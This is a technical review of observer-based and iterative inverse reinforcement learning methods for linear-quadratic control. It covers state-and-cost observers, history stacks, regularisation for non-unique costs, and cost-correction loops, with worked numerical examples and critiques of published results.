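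Changes of target are a more natural source of information than a probing signal. Each time an operator sends an aircraft to a new waypoint, the expert has a new error to correct and the learner sees a new transient. In the scalar example, a new target one unit away restores the smallest eigenvalue to 0.19, and continued target changes keep the data informative. The learner must know each target and the steady input that holds the system there, but it does not need access to the expert's controls.

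## Estimating the state and the cost together with an observer

The optimality equations contain the expert's whole state, but a learner can rarely measure all of it. Suppose that in the two-state example a sensor measures only x₁. The learner then has to estimate x₂ before it can write any equation for the cost. Control engineers normally estimate unmeasured states with an observer, and Self, Coleman, Bai and Kamalapurkar extended the observer to estimate the cost as well.

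### A running copy of the system

Let y = Cx be the sensor output, with C = [1 0] if the sensor measures only x₁. A learner that knows A and B and measures u can simulate the system with dx̂/dt = Ax̂ + Bu. This simulation alone does not give a usable estimate here, because the error x̃ = x − x̂ obeys dx̃/dt = Ax̃, so any mistake in the starting state grows as e³·⁷³ᵗ.

A Luenberger observer, named after David Luenberger, corrects the copy in proportion to the gap between the measured and the predicted output:

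dx̂/dt = Ax̂ + Bu + L(y − Cx̂)

Subtracting this from the true dynamics gives

dx̃/dt = (A − LC)x̃

The input has cancelled, so the error behaves the same way whatever the expert does. The designer chooses L so that the eigenvalues, or poles, of A − LC have negative real parts. The lecture notes for the University of Illinois' *ECE 486 Control Systems* prove that a convergent observer exists if the system is observable, meaning that the matrix with rows C, CA, …, CAⁿ⁻¹ has rank n. In the two-state example, this matrix is [1 0; 2 1], which has rank 2. The learner can infer x₂ because x₂ affects how fast x₁ changes.

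Self and colleagues place the observer's poles at −2 and −4. The trace of A − LC is 4 − l₁ and its determinant is 1 − 2l₁ + l₂. Setting these to −6 and 8 gives L = [10; 27]. If the learner starts with the right x₁ but is wrong about x₂ by one unit, its error in x₂ is 3e⁻²ᵗ − 2e⁻⁴ᵗ, which is 0.37 after one second and 0.05 after two.

That is too slow for an undisturbed expert. Starting from (1, 1), the expert is only 0.28 from its target after one second and 0.005 after two, so the error in the estimate soon exceeds the state. A common design rule, according to IEEE, makes the observer's poles three to five times faster than the slowest closed-loop pole, or between about −11 and −18 here. With poles at −12 and −14, the error in x₂ falls to 0.013 after half a second, when the expert is still about one unit from its target. But L rises to [30; 227], and white noise in the sensor then causes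 an error in x̂₂ about four times as large as before.

### Adding the weights to the state

An unknown constant can be treated as a state that never changes. Lecture notes from Linköping University describe this as a general way to estimate parameters. For the inverse problem, the learner appends the vector w of unknown cost and value-function weights to x:

dx/dt = Ax + Bu, dw/dt = 0

It also needs measurements that depend on w, and the sensor output y = Cx does not. The optimality equations fill this gap. With r = 1.5 in the two-state example, the control equation is

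4x₁s₁₁ + (x₁ + 4x₂)s₁₂ + x₂s₂₂ = −3u

The learner measures u, so it can treat −3u as a sensor reading of the combination on the left. The Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation gives a second such reading, −1.5u². With a diagonal Q, the extended state has seven entries (two states and five weights), and the learner has three outputs.

In general, the equations at one instant are F(x, u)w = c(u), where F has m + 1 rows and c contains the terms with the fixed first entry of R. If the expert's input includes a known added probing signal, the total input drives the copy of the system, but F and c must use only the part that the expert chose.

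The extended problem is nonlinear because F multiplies unknown states by unknown weights, and the Linköping notes caution that this kind of parameter estimation has many pitfalls. Self and colleagues simplify it by using the gap in y to correct only x̂, and the gap in the optimality equations to correct only ŵ, so a bad early guess of the cost cannot worsen the state estimate. This separation discards some information because the expert's input depends on x₂, and a learner that already had a good estimate of the cost could use the input to improve x̂₂.

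### The memoryless observer

The first version uses only current measurements. With F̂ = F(x̂, u), it is

dx̂/dt = Ax̂ + Bu + L(y − Cx̂)

dŵ/dt = γF̂'G(c − F̂ŵ)

where G is a symmetric positive definite gain matrix and

γ = 1 / (1 + ν‖F̂'F̂‖)

for some constant ν ≥ 0. (Self and colleagues write K₁ and K₂ for L and G.) Since F̂ is partly quadratic in the state and input, the factor γ prevents violent updates when the signals are large. It tends to 1 when they are small, so it does nothing to strengthen a fading signal.

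The convergence proof takes the two errors in turn. The state error decays exponentially because of the choice of L. For the weight error w̃ = w − ŵ, substituting c = F(x, u)w gives

dw̃/dt = −γF̂'GF̂w̃ + γF̂'G(F̂ − F)w

The first term reduces the weight error. The second is a disturbance caused by the error in the state estimate, and it vanishes as x̂ approaches x if the states and inputs are bounded.

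If F̂ is persistently exciting, the first term alone would make w̃ decay exponentially. A linear system with that property is input-to-state stable, so the error stays bounded if the disturbance is bounded and vanishes if the disturbance vanishes. The estimated weights therefore converge to their true values.

The learner needs persistent excitation because it never has enough equations at any one instant to determine the weights. In the two-state example, F̂ has two rows for five weights, so F̂'F̂ is always singular. Self and colleagues point out that only the integral of F̂'F̂ over a finite window has to be positive definite.

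An undisturbed expert cannot meet this condition, for the same reason as with the gradient update in the previous section. Self and colleagues warn that the memoryless observer could become unstable once excitation is lost. With an exact model and no noise, the weights would stop improving but stay bounded, since the first term never increases the error and the exponentially decaying disturbance can add only a finite amount. Instability can come from sensor noise or model error, whose effects do not die away and can accumulate in directions where the data no longer correct the weights.

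### The history stack observer

The second version keeps the same state observer but replaces the current optimality equations with a history stack of N recorded points, Σ̂w = b:

dŵ/dt = H(Σ̂'Σ̂)⁻¹Σ̂'(b − Σ̂ŵ)

The gain H (K₄ in the paper) is symmetric and positive definite. The learner sets H to zero until the stack first has full rank, because the inverse does not exist before then.

Multiplying out the right-hand side makes the update easier to understand. The product (Σ̂'Σ̂)⁻¹Σ̂'b is the least-squares solution ŵ_LS for the current stack, so

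dŵ/dt = H(ŵ_LS − ŵ)

The estimate moves towards the batch solution at a rate set by H. If H = hI and the stack is fixed, the gap shrinks as e⁻ʰᵗ in every direction, however unevenly the data cover the weights. In the scalar example with one stored point, the concurrent-learning update took 24 seconds at a constant gain, or 11 with forgetting, to remove 99 per cent of the error in its weaker direction. The update with H equal to the identity takes 4.6 seconds in both directions. But if the stack is nearly singular, small errors in the stored states can still change ŵ_LS a lot.

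Let e = w − ŵ_LS be the error in the least-squares solution, which comes entirely from errors in the stored state estimates. Then

dw̃/dt = −Hw̃ + He

and if the eigenvalues of H stay between h₁ and h₂,

d(½‖w̃‖²)/dt ≤ −h₁‖w̃‖² + h₂‖w̃‖‖e‖

The weight error therefore shrinks whenever it exceeds (h₂/h₁)‖e‖. Self and colleagues use an inequality of this kind to derive the same two guarantees as for concurrent learning. With finitely informative data, e eventually stays constant and the weight error is ultimately bounded. With persistently informative data, both tend to zero.

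The second guarantee needs the positive threshold on the smallest eigenvalue from the 2022 definition. The 2020 paper requires only full rank. Suppose that in the scalar example the state is e⁻²ᵗ and the observer has L = 2, so that an initial error of 0.1 decays as 0.1e⁻ᵗ. A point stored when the true state is ρ times the estimate gives

s = 3ρ, q = 9ρ² − 6ρ

Because the state decays faster than the error, x̂ eventually consists almost entirely of error and ρ tends to zero. The inferred s and q then tend to zero instead of 3, even though x̂ converges to x and the stack has full rank at every nonzero x̂. The threshold excludes this case. With L = 4, the error decays as e⁻³ᵗ, ρ tends to 1, and both weights converge to 3.

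### Simulations without noise

Self and colleagues tested both observers on the two-state system, measuring only x₁. The expert's input included the large sinusoidal probing signal described earlier, which the learner knew. This signal kept the state far from zero, so poles at −2 and −4 were fast enough. The stack held five points, which gave ten equations for the five weights, and the learner replaced it every 0.5 seconds if it could collect a full new set.

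They ran the history stack observer with H = I, with H = 0.5I and with a gain that rises over time:

H(t) = 0.5(1 − 0.9e⁻ᵗ)I

(The paper gives the two constant gains a minus sign, which would make the weights diverge. The theorem requires positive gains, and the plot labels of −1 and −0.5 are the resulting poles.) The memoryless observer had a single setting, G = 10,000I. The error was the sum of the five relative errors in the weights.

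All four versions converged to the true weights. The history stack observers converged much faster than the memoryless one, but with constant gains they had a larger initial error.

That early error arises because the first stack contains poor state estimates. After half a second, 83 per cent of any initial error in x₂ remains. The least-squares solution for these data can be far from the true weights, and a high gain moves the learner's weights quickly towards that solution. If the learner uses its first stack from 0.5 to 1 second, the weights cover 39 per cent of the distance to the wrong solution with H = I and 22 per cent with H = 0.5I. The rising gain reduces this to 13 per cent. It starts at 0.05 and reaches 0.48 after three seconds, when the state estimates are much better. Compared with a constant gain of 0.5, the slow start delays later convergence by only 0.9 seconds.

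The four-state test in *On model-based online inverse reinforcement learning* uses

A' = [2 0 3 3; 4 3 2 5; 1 6 2 6; 0 2 6 2], B' = [7 4 3 2; 2 5 3 6]

with Q = diag(2, 5, 8, 11), R = diag(1.5, 0.5) and sensors for the first two states. (The printed optimal policy lacks its minus sign.) A random signal between 0 and 10 provided the excitation. With diagonal Q and R there are 15 unknown weights, few enough for the stack to reach full rank.

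The history stack observer, with either a rising gain or a Kalman gain, converged within the 100 seconds plotted. The plot for the memoryless observer runs to 10,000 seconds. The size of this difference depends on the gains, but the memoryless observer has only three equations for 15 weights at each instant, and a higher gain cannot change that. A very high gain makes the weights satisfy those three equations almost immediately, but the observer cannot correct the remaining error until the signals change.

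### The Kalman-filter version

So far the designer has chosen L and H by hand. A Kalman filter calculates the gain from the expected size of the errors. If W is the covariance of random disturbances to the state and V that of the sensor noise, the filter tracks the covariance P of its own estimation error:

dP/dt = AP + PA' + W − PC'V⁻¹CP

and sets L = PC'V⁻¹. In the steady state, this is the Riccati equation of the linear-quadratic regulator with A' and C' in place of A and B. The gain is high while the estimate is uncertain and lower if the sensor is noisy.

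Self and colleagues calculate separate Kalman gains for the state and the weights. In noise-free runs of 100 seconds, the summed relative error averaged 0.045 with Kalman gains and 0.91 with the gain H(t) = 0.15(1 − 0.9e⁻ᵗ)I. Over the last 30 seconds, the averages were about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ with Kalman gains and 8.4 × 10⁻⁵ with H(t).

The low value of H accounts for nearly all of this gap. If the stack were exact from the start, an initial error E would average 0.075E over the whole run and 6.9 × 10⁻⁶E over the last 30 seconds. Under that assumption, both published averages for the rising gain give the same initial error, about 12.1, so the least-squares solution must have been accurate early on and the estimate was slow to follow it. A Kalman gain that starts high removes this delay.

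Self and colleagues prove nothing about noisy measurements, so the case for the Kalman version under noise rests on simulations, which a later section compares. Two of the filter's usual assumptions fail when it estimates the weights. Noise in the state enters the coefficients Σ̂ as well as the measured side of the equations. The learner also reuses the same stored points at every update, so a filter that treats them as new measurements underestimates the error in its estimate.

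### Compared with earlier concurrent learning

The observers work for any observable linear system. Earlier online methods needed either the full state or a system in Brunovsky canonical form, in which the state consists of the outputs and their derivatives. The two-state system does not have this form, since dx₁/dt = 2x₁ + x₂ + 2u contains the input. Self and colleagues therefore had to modify the earlier state estimator before they could compare the methods.

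The Kalman version is a smaller departure than it may seem. For constant weights, the filter's covariance equation is

dP/dt = W − PΣ̂'V⁻¹Σ̂P

which closely resembles the equation for the concurrent-learning gain Γ, with a constant W in place of the forgetting term βΓ. In a direction without data, P grows linearly where Γ grows exponentially. The larger practical change is that the state estimator can now be a Kalman filter too.

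However, the learner must know A, B and C, so the observers are best suited to a vehicle that has already been modelled but can only be partly measured. Kamalapurkar estimated the state and the model parameters together, as did Self and colleagues in their work with limited data. In *Online inverse reinforcement learning for systems with disturbances*, Self, Abudia and Kamalapurkar also estimated the external disturbances acting on the expert.

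They also inherit the requirement for a unique cost, since (Σ̂'Σ̂)⁻¹ does not exist if several costs fit the data. In *Pilot Performance modeling via observer-based inverse reinforcement learning*, Town, Morrison and Kamalapurkar (2023) flew a quadcopter in 13 trials. The history stack observer diverged because the cost was not unique, while a regularised version converged.

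## Converging to an equivalent cost when the true one cannot be identified

The history stack observer uses the inverse of Σ̂'Σ̂, which does not exist when several cost functions fit the data. Rounding errors can still make the computed matrix barely invertible, and the least-squares solution can then become very large.

Town and colleagues avoid this with a regularised history stack observer, which keeps the same state estimator but updates the weights by

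dŵ/dt = ΓΣ̂'(b − Σ̂ŵ)

where Γ (K₄ in the paper) can be any positive definite matrix. This is the form of the concurrent-learning update, without the differential equation for Γ. In their experiments, they choose

Γ = (Σ̂'Σ̂ + εI)⁻¹

with a small positive ε. This inverse always exists, and ε = 0 would give back the original observer with H = I.

Self and colleagues proved convergence by following the distance between ŵ and the true weights, which is no longer a useful measure. In the two-state example, the line of equivalent costs has the following direction in the space of weights (s₁₁, s₁₂, s₂₂, q₁₁, q₁₂, q₂₂):

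v = (1, −4, 16, 20, −33, −56)

Since Σ̂v = 0, a learner can find a perfectly good equivalent cost and still be far from the true weights. Town and colleagues therefore follow the residual

η = b − Σ̂ŵ

which they write as Δ. Apart from its sign, it is the stack of all the inverse Bellman errors and control residuals, and with exact data it is zero for every equivalent cost.

### Three conditions on the data

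The two familiar conditions are that the stored states span the state space and that their products x̂x̂' span the symmetric matrices. The third is that b lies in the range of Σ̂, so at least one set of weights satisfies all the stored equations.

The learner can monitor all three conditions during the run. X contains the stored states and Z the upper-triangular entries of their products, arranged in columns as before. The first two conditions hold when the smallest eigenvalues of XX' and ZZ' are positive. The third holds if adding b to Σ̂ as a column leaves the rank unchanged.

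Convergence of the state estimates to the true states does not imply that the third condition holds from some finite time onwards, although Town and colleagues argue that it does. If the scalar learner has stored two points, with state estimates that are 10 per cent and 1 per cent too high, the control equations require s = 2.73 at the first point and s = 2.97 at the second. Better estimates narrow this gap but generally close it only in the limit. A numerical rank test will succeed earlier, once the mismatch falls below its tolerance.

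If Σ is the stack with the true states, then b = Σw for the true weights w, so the part of b outside the range of Σ̂ has norm at most ‖(Σ − Σ̂)w‖. The residual for each stack therefore tends to a small value instead of zero, and that value shrinks as the learner replaces old state estimates with better ones.

### Why the residual vanishes

Suppose that the stack is fixed and meets the third condition. Differentiating the residual gives

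dη/dt = −Σ̂ΓΣ̂'η

d(½‖η‖²)/dt = −η'Σ̂ΓΣ̂'η

The residual can never grow, but it might stop shrinking before it reaches zero, because the right-hand side is zero whenever Σ̂'η = 0, which holds for many non-zero vectors η. In the two-state example, five points give ten equations of rank 5, so Σ̂' has a five-dimensional null space in which the residual could stop shrinking.

The third condition rules this out. If b = Σ̂w₀ for some w₀, then η = Σ̂(w₀ − ŵ), so the residual always stays in the range of Σ̂. If it were also in the null space of Σ̂', then

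‖η‖² = (w₀ − ŵ)'Σ̂'η = 0

The residual can therefore come to rest only at zero. Town and colleagues complete the proof with the invariance principle, a theorem about where trajectories end up when a Lyapunov function stops decreasing. A direct estimate gives a rate as well. If γ is the smallest eigenvalue of Γ and λ the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of Σ̂'Σ̂, then

‖η(t)‖ ≤ e^(−γλt)‖η(0)‖

The zero eigenvalues, which made the original observer fail, do not appear.

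When the learner replaces its stack, the residual can jump, since it now measures errors at different points. With exact data and the gain used in the experiments, another quantity does not jump. For any weights w that satisfy the optimality equations,

d(w − ŵ)/dt = −(Σ'Σ + εI)⁻¹Σ'Σ(w − ŵ)

The product of the two matrices is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues. The estimate therefore never moves away from any equivalent cost, whichever stack it uses.

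### From a zero residual to the expert's gain

If the stored states are exact and meet the first two conditions, η = 0 gives B'Ŝ = R̂K, as before. If R̂ is also invertible, R̂⁻¹B'Ŝ is the expert's gain and x'M̂x = 0 at every stored point, where

M̂ = A'Ŝ + ŜA − ŜBR̂⁻¹B'Ŝ + Q̂

is the error in the Riccati equation. The second condition then implies that M̂ = 0. Town and colleagues show this for an off-diagonal entry by combining the products xx' into a matrix with ones in positions (j, k) and (k, j) and zeros elsewhere, which gives 2M̂ⱼₖ = 0.

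In an earlier conference version, Town and colleagues did not impose the condition on the products, and called a cost equivalent if its Riccati error was zero at the stored points. This is a much weaker result. In the two-state example, with points only at (1, 1) and (1, −1) and with S and R at their true values, Q = diag(11, 2) fits the data as well as the true diag(2, 11) but has a different optimal gain.

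The expert with two unconnected scalar tasks and gains of 3 and 4 shows why R̂ must be invertible. Setting r₁₁ = 1 fixes the scale of the cost for the first task only. The equations for the second task still hold when s₂₂ = q₂₂ = r₂₂ = 0. R̂ is then singular, the second row of B'Ŝ = R̂K becomes 0 = 0, and the inferred cost does not determine how the expert performs the second task.

If R is diagonal, the learner can keep R's diagonal entries above a small positive limit by cancelling any part of the update that would take them below it. Town and colleagues state that the residual then falls at least as fast as before, but this can fail because the cancellation removes part of the correction. If Γ is constant, a suitably weighted distance from an equivalent cost within the limits still decreases, and can replace the residual in the proof. Town and colleagues offer no comparable safeguard for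 a full R.

### When the learner has to estimate the state

With estimated states, Town and colleagues prove convergence to an approximately equivalent cost. For a chosen tolerance ϖ, this means that ‖M̂‖ and the error in the gain are both at most ϖ. If x̃ = x − x̂ is the state error at a stored point, Δ its control residual and K̂ = R̂⁻¹B'Ŝ, then

‖(K̂ − K)x̂‖ ≤ ½‖R̂⁻¹Δ‖ + ‖Kx̃‖

The update reduces the first term. The second term falls only when the learner replaces the point with a later one, so the theorem requires the oldest point in the final stack to be recent enough. How recent depends on the tolerance, the expert's gain, the observer's poles, Γ and the conditioning of X and Z. The smallest eigenvalues of XX' and ZZ' must also stay above a fixed positive threshold, and R̂⁻¹ must stay bounded.

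The expert's behaviour must therefore remain informative until the state estimates are accurate. In the two-state example, with observer poles at −2 and −4, the state error takes about 1.15 seconds to fall tenfold. The state of an undisturbed expert shrinks by a factor of nearly 60 in that time, so a tight tolerance requires a faster observer or a probing signal that keeps the expert moving.

### The three-state experiment

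Town and colleagues tested the observer on a system with three states, three inputs and three sensors. Its input matrix is

B = [1 2 −1; −1 3 4; 1 2 −3]

and its other two matrices can be written in terms of B:

C = B⁻¹, A = B diag(1, 2, 3) B⁻¹

The expert's cost has R = diag(1, 4, 7) and a Q with non-zero off-diagonal entries. The learner assumes R is diagonal with a first entry of 1, which leaves 14 unknowns: six in S, six in Q and two in R.

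They constructed the system from separate tasks and then changed the coordinates to hide this structure. In the coordinates z = Cx, the problem is

dz₁/dt = z₁ + u₁, with running cost 4z₁² + u₁²

dz₂/dt = 2z₂ + u₂, with running cost z₂² + 4u₂²

dz₃/dt = 3z₃ + u₃, with running cost 3z₃² + 7u₃²

Multiplying the second or third cost by any positive number does not change the expert's behaviour, so there are only 12 independent equations for the 14 unknowns. This makes the experiment a good test of non-uniqueness. It is a weak test of learning from partial measurements, however, because the learner could calculate the whole state from the sensor measurements z, as x = Bz.

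The 20 known sinusoids in the expert's input had a magnitude of 0.5 and frequencies between 0.001 and 1 Hz. The learner recorded data every 0.05 seconds. It replaced a full stack once the condition number of Σ̂'Σ̂ + εI fell below 100,000 or two seconds had passed. Its slowest observer pole was at −0.1, so each tenfold reduction in the state error took about 23 seconds.

Over 300 seconds, the residual converged to zero and the estimated gain converged to the expert's, while Q̂ and R̂ settled at values different from the expert's. The data conditions failed during part of the run but held at the end, so Town and colleagues conclude that the conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

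They then changed the first entry of A from −0.2 to 1, which couples the three tasks, and the observer recovered the true Q and R. They attribute the unique solution to the absence of product structure. Over an infinite horizon, uniqueness here also depends on the assumption that R is diagonal. With a full R, there would be 17 unknowns and a rank of at most 15, and many costs would fit again.

### The initial guess determines the cost

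Town and colleagues report that the equivalent cost their observer reaches depends on the initial weights. With exact data and the gain used in the experiments, the update never changes the part of ŵ that lies along directions with no effect on the equations, so ŵ converges to the equivalent cost nearest to the initial weights.

In the two-state example, v'ŵ keeps its initial value. If c again labels the equivalent costs, with c = 0 for the true one, the learner ends at

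c = 0.0941 + v'ŵ(0)/4898

| Initial guess (all other weights zero) | c | Q reached | Positive semidefinite? |
|---|---|---|---|
| all weights zero | 0.094 | [3.88 −3.11; −3.11 5.73] | yes |
| q₂₂ = 5 | 0.037 | [2.74 −1.22; −1.22 8.93] | yes |
| q₂₂ = 10 | −0.020 | [1.60 0.67; 0.67 12.13] | yes |
| q₁₁ = 10 | 0.135 | [4.70 −4.45; −4.45 3.44] | no |

All four results satisfy the Riccati equation and give the expert's gain. However, the last is not an acceptable cost, because an agent that started at the state (1, 1.73) and did nothing would accumulate an ever more negative cost as its state grew. The theorems do not require Q̂ to be positive semidefinite, so the learner has to check this separately.

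The sign of R̂ needs checking too. If the learner in the three-state experiment had exact states and started with all weights at zero, it would converge to R̂ = diag(1, −0.15, −4.0). This matrix is invertible and R̂⁻¹B'Ŝ equals the expert's gain, but the cost rewards large inputs in two of the three tasks. Starting from random weights with a standard deviation of 1, as Town and colleagues did, would hardly ever change the sign of the third entry. Their run may have ended with a different R̂, since errors in the early state estimates also change the weights.

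A designer who already has a plausible cost can use this dependence by starting the learner from that cost and its Riccati solution. The learner then changes the initial cost only as much as needed to fit the data, although which cost counts as nearest to the initial one depends on the units of the states and inputs.

The quadcopter flights show the same dependence on real hardware. A linear-quadratic controller stood in for the human pilot, and the learner started each of the 13 flights from random weights. The average error in the gain was only 2.7 × 10⁻⁸, but Town and colleagues found a different equivalent cost on each flight.

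### The comparison with ridge regression

Ridge regression is a standard way to solve equations with too little information. It minimises ‖b − Σ̂w‖² + ε‖w‖², and its solution is

ŵ = (Σ̂'Σ̂ + εI)⁻¹Σ̂'b

The observer's gain contains the same inverse. Even so, Town and colleagues found that their observer converged to an equivalent cost in the three-state experiment, but offline ridge regression on all the recorded data did not. They call the observer's exact convergence surprising because ridge regression has an error that depends on ε.

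In ridge regression, the penalty ε biases the solution so that Σ̂'(b − Σ̂ŵ) = εŵ. In the observer, ε affects only the gain, so the weights stop changing where Σ̂'(b − Σ̂ŵ) = 0. Starting from zero weights, one discrete observer step of length one gives the ridge solution. Each further step applies ridge regression to the remaining residual, which gradually removes the bias.

Along an eigenvector of Σ̂'Σ̂ with eigenvalue λ, ridge regression started from the same zero guess leaves a fraction ε/(λ + ε) of the initial error for good. The observer leaves

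e^(−λt/(λ + ε))

after time t, which tends to zero for every positive λ. This also accounts for something that Town and colleagues noticed in the quadcopter flights and could not explain, namely that a large ε slows convergence. In the scalar example with one stored point at x = 1, removing 99 per cent of the error in the weaker direction takes 4.7 seconds with ε = 0.002 and about 29 seconds with ε = 1.

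However, the bias from ε is probably too small to explain why ridge regression failed. With ε = 0.002, the value used in the quadcopter flights, ridge regression on that single scalar point gives q = 2.96 instead of 3. More data make the eigenvalues larger and the bias smaller, and the three-state run could supply up to 6,000 records.

The methods also used different data. The observer repeatedly discarded old state estimates, while ridge regression used all of them, including those from the first tens of seconds, when the slow observer pole still left large errors. In the scalar example, if the learner records x = 1 twice and one estimate is 10 per cent too high, ordinary least squares gives q = 2.41, an error of 20 per cent even with ε = 0.

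The choice among equivalent costs may have made matters worse. On exact data, ridge regression with a very small ε gives nearly the same result as an observer started from zero. In this experiment, the second entry of the observer's R̂ is −0.15. The second row of the gain is calculated by dividing by that entry, which makes small errors in the weights about seven times as large.

Town and colleagues could have separated the effect of the method from that of the data by running ridge regression either on the observer's final stack or on all the records with the exact states, which the learner can calculate from the sensor readings in this system. They report neither test, so their comparison does not show that the observer is better than ridge regression on the same data.

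## Correcting a learner's cost until it acts like the expert

The methods described so far search for a cost that satisfies the optimality equations on the expert's data. Wenqian Xue, Bosen Lian, Frank Lewis and their co-authors have developed another family of methods, in which the learner controls its own system. The learner guesses Q, computes a policy, compares that policy with the expert's, corrects Q and repeats. Any equivalent cost is sufficient, since the aim is to act like the expert.

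### The correction loop

*Data-Driven Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Expert-Learner Zero-Sum Games* (Xue, Lian and colleagues, 2023) describes a loop that allows for an adversary and has three steps without one. The learner's system has the same A and B as the expert's, and the learner fixes R in advance. K is the expert's gain, which the learner can estimate by least squares.

1. Solve (A − BK)'Sᵢ + Sᵢ(A − BK) + Qᵢ + K'RK = 0 for Sᵢ.
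2. Set the learner's gain to Kᵢ₊₁ = R⁻¹B'Sᵢ.
3. Correct the cost to Qᵢ₊₁ = −A'Sᵢ − SᵢA + Kᵢ₊₁'RKᵢ₊₁.

The first step computes the cost of the expert's policy under the learner's current Q. The second step improves on that policy, which gives a new gain Kᵢ₊₁. If no improvement is possible, Kᵢ₊₁ equals the expert's gain K and the learner has finished. Otherwise, the third step solves the Riccati equation for a new Q that makes Kᵢ₊₁ optimal.

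Gießler and colleagues describe the forward counterpart, Kleinman's algorithm, which keeps Q fixed and uses the latest gain in the first step, so the gain converges to the optimum for Q. The inverse version changes Q and always uses the expert's gain in the first step.

Combining the three steps gives a simpler formula for the correction:

Qᵢ₊₁ = Qᵢ + (K − Kᵢ₊₁)'R(K − Kᵢ₊₁)

In the scalar example, with k = 3 and r = 1, the steps become s = (q + 9)/4, a new gain equal to s, and a new q of s² − 2s. Starting from q = 1:

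| Iteration | q | s and new gain | Corrected q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.500 | 1.250 |
| 2 | 1.250 | 2.563 | 1.441 |
| 3 | 1.441 | 2.610 | 1.593 |

The values move towards the correct q = 3 and gain of 3, but slowly. At each iteration the gain error shrinks by only a quarter of its square. Getting within 0.01 of the target takes about 390 iterations, and within 0.001 about 4,000. Larger systems have the same problem because the correction to Q is always quadratic in the gain error.

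This also makes it risky to stop iterating once Q barely changes. In the scalar example, q changes by only 0.0001 per iteration while the gain is still off by 0.01 and q is off by 0.04.

Each new gain is optimal for the corrected Q, so if Q starts positive definite, every intermediate policy stabilises the system. The learner can therefore apply any of them safely while it continues to learn.

### Which starting costs work

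Xue and colleagues prove convergence for any starting cost Q₀ with 0 < Q₀ ≤ Q̂, where Q̂ is a positive definite equivalent cost for the chosen R. Here Q₀ ≤ Q̂ means that Q̂ − Q₀ is positive semidefinite. The limit is an equivalent cost, which may differ from the expert's own.

The upper limit matters because the loop can only increase Q. In the scalar example, Q̂ = 3. If the learner starts from q = 4, the first gain is 3.25 and the 21st is above 60. The learner does not know Q̂, so a small multiple of the identity is the safest starting value.

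The theorem also assumes that a suitable Q̂ exists, which is not guaranteed. For the spiralling vehicle from earlier, with dx/dt = u and K = [2 1; −1 2], no suitable Q̂ exists for any R. If R and Q₀ are multiples of the identity, the loop keeps increasing Q forever.

Estimation errors can cause the same problem. For two identical scalar systems with k = 3, if least squares estimates the expert's gain as [3 0.01; −0.01 3], again no cost reproduces that estimate exactly. The learner's gain approaches the estimate, passes it and keeps growing. The learner should therefore keep the Q whose gain came closest to the expert's instead of waiting for Q to settle.

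### Adversaries and other players

In the full version by Xue and colleagues, a disturbance d also acts on the system:

dx/dt = Ax + Bu + Dd

The expert chooses u to minimise the integral of x'Qx + u'Ru − γ²d'd, assuming that an adversary chooses the disturbance d to maximise it. The constant γ sets how heavily disturbances are penalised. The worst disturbance is d = D'Sx/γ², where S solves the Riccati equation with the added term SDD'S/γ².

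The learner fixes γ as well as R. In the modified loop, the first step uses

Wᵢ = Qᵢ + Sᵢ₋₁DD'Sᵢ₋₁/γ²

in place of Qᵢ, starting from W₀ = Q₀. Substituting this into the other steps shows that Wᵢ follows the same correction formula as Qᵢ did before. The learner's gains are therefore identical with and without the adversary. The adversary only changes how much of W the learner attributes to Q.

In the scalar example with D = 1, the inferred weight is q = 3 − 9/γ². This is 2.99 for γ = 40 and 2 for γ = 3, but −1 for γ = 1.5, so no acceptable cost exists when γ is too small. The learner cannot determine the right γ from the expert's gain.

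*Data-Driven Inverse Reinforcement Learning Control for Linear Multiplayer Games* extends the approach to several experts who each have their own cost. The model-free algorithms of Asl, Le and colleagues (2026) cover two-player zero-sum games and also estimate the input penalties. This addresses a limitation that Town and colleagues note in some earlier methods, which find an equivalent state penalty but do not estimate the input penalty R.

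### A faster correction for tracking problems

Xue, Kolaric and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Tracking Control Based on Inverse Optimal Control*, combine an optimal control update, a gradient-descent correction and an inverse optimal control update. They also characterise all the weights that lead to the same target policy.

In *Inverse optimal output tracking for continuous-time linear systems*, Mo, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use a similar scheme for an expert whose output follows a moving target. They combine the system and the target into one larger state and discount future costs at a rate γ, which is unrelated to any adversary here. This turns the tracking problem into an ordinary linear-quadratic one, with (γ/2)I subtracted from the drift matrix. The learner is given the model, R and the expert's gain.

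It solves the Riccati equation once for its starting Q and then repeats two updates, where Kᵢ = R⁻¹B'Sᵢ:

Sᵢ₊₁ = Sᵢ − α[(Kᵢ − K)'R⁻¹B' + BR⁻¹(Kᵢ − K)]

Qᵢ₊₁ = −A'Sᵢ₊₁ − Sᵢ₊₁A + Sᵢ₊₁BR⁻¹B'Sᵢ₊₁

The first method is gradient descent on the squared difference between the two gains, with learning rate α. In the scalar example with α = 0.25, each update halves the gain error. Three updates from q = 1 raise the gain from 2.41 to 2.93 and q to 2.71. The method also works when q starts too high, for example at q = 8.

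Mo and colleagues prove that the learner's gain converges to the expert's. They also state that a suitable learning rate keeps S positive definite, but this is not true in general. The update for S never uses the corrected Q, and it leaves the part of S that has no effect on the gain at its initial value, which may not fit the expert's gain.

The two-state example shows the consequence. Starting from Q equal to the identity, with r = 1.5, the gain converges to [4.14 5.53], but the cost converges to

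Q = [−2.48 7.40; 7.40 23.56]

which rewards errors in x₁, and S is not positive definite either. No learning rate small enough for convergence avoids this. Starting from five times the identity happens to give Q = [1.87 0.21; 0.21 11.36], which is acceptable and close to the true diag(2, 11). The slower loop has no such problem. It also converges from the identity, because diag(2, 11) is a valid Q̂, and its Q stays positive definite throughout.

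### Replacing the model with measurements

The three-step loop requires the learner to know A and B. To remove this requirement, Xue and colleagues integrate the value equation over short intervals of recorded data. Suppose that the expert applies u = −Kx + v, where v is a known probing signal, and that there is no adversary. The first two steps of the loop then imply

d(x'Sᵢx)/dt = −x'(Qᵢ + K'RK)x + 2v'RKᵢ₊₁x

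Since Kx = v − u, integrating from t to t + T gives

x(t+T)'Sᵢx(t+T) − x(t)'Sᵢx(t) − 2∫v'RKᵢ₊₁x dτ = −∫[x'Qᵢx + (u − v)'R(u − v)] dτ

The unknowns Sᵢ and Kᵢ₊₁ both appear linearly, and the learner measures or chooses everything else. Each interval gives one equation, so the learner stacks several and solves them by least squares.

The scalar example shows why the probing signal is necessary. Without it, x² falls by 0.330 in the first tenth of a second from x = 1, and its integral over that interval is 0.0824. With q = 1, this gives s = 10 × 0.0824/0.330 = 2.50, the same value as before. But the new gain is bs/r, and as shown earlier, data from an undisturbed expert do not determine b.

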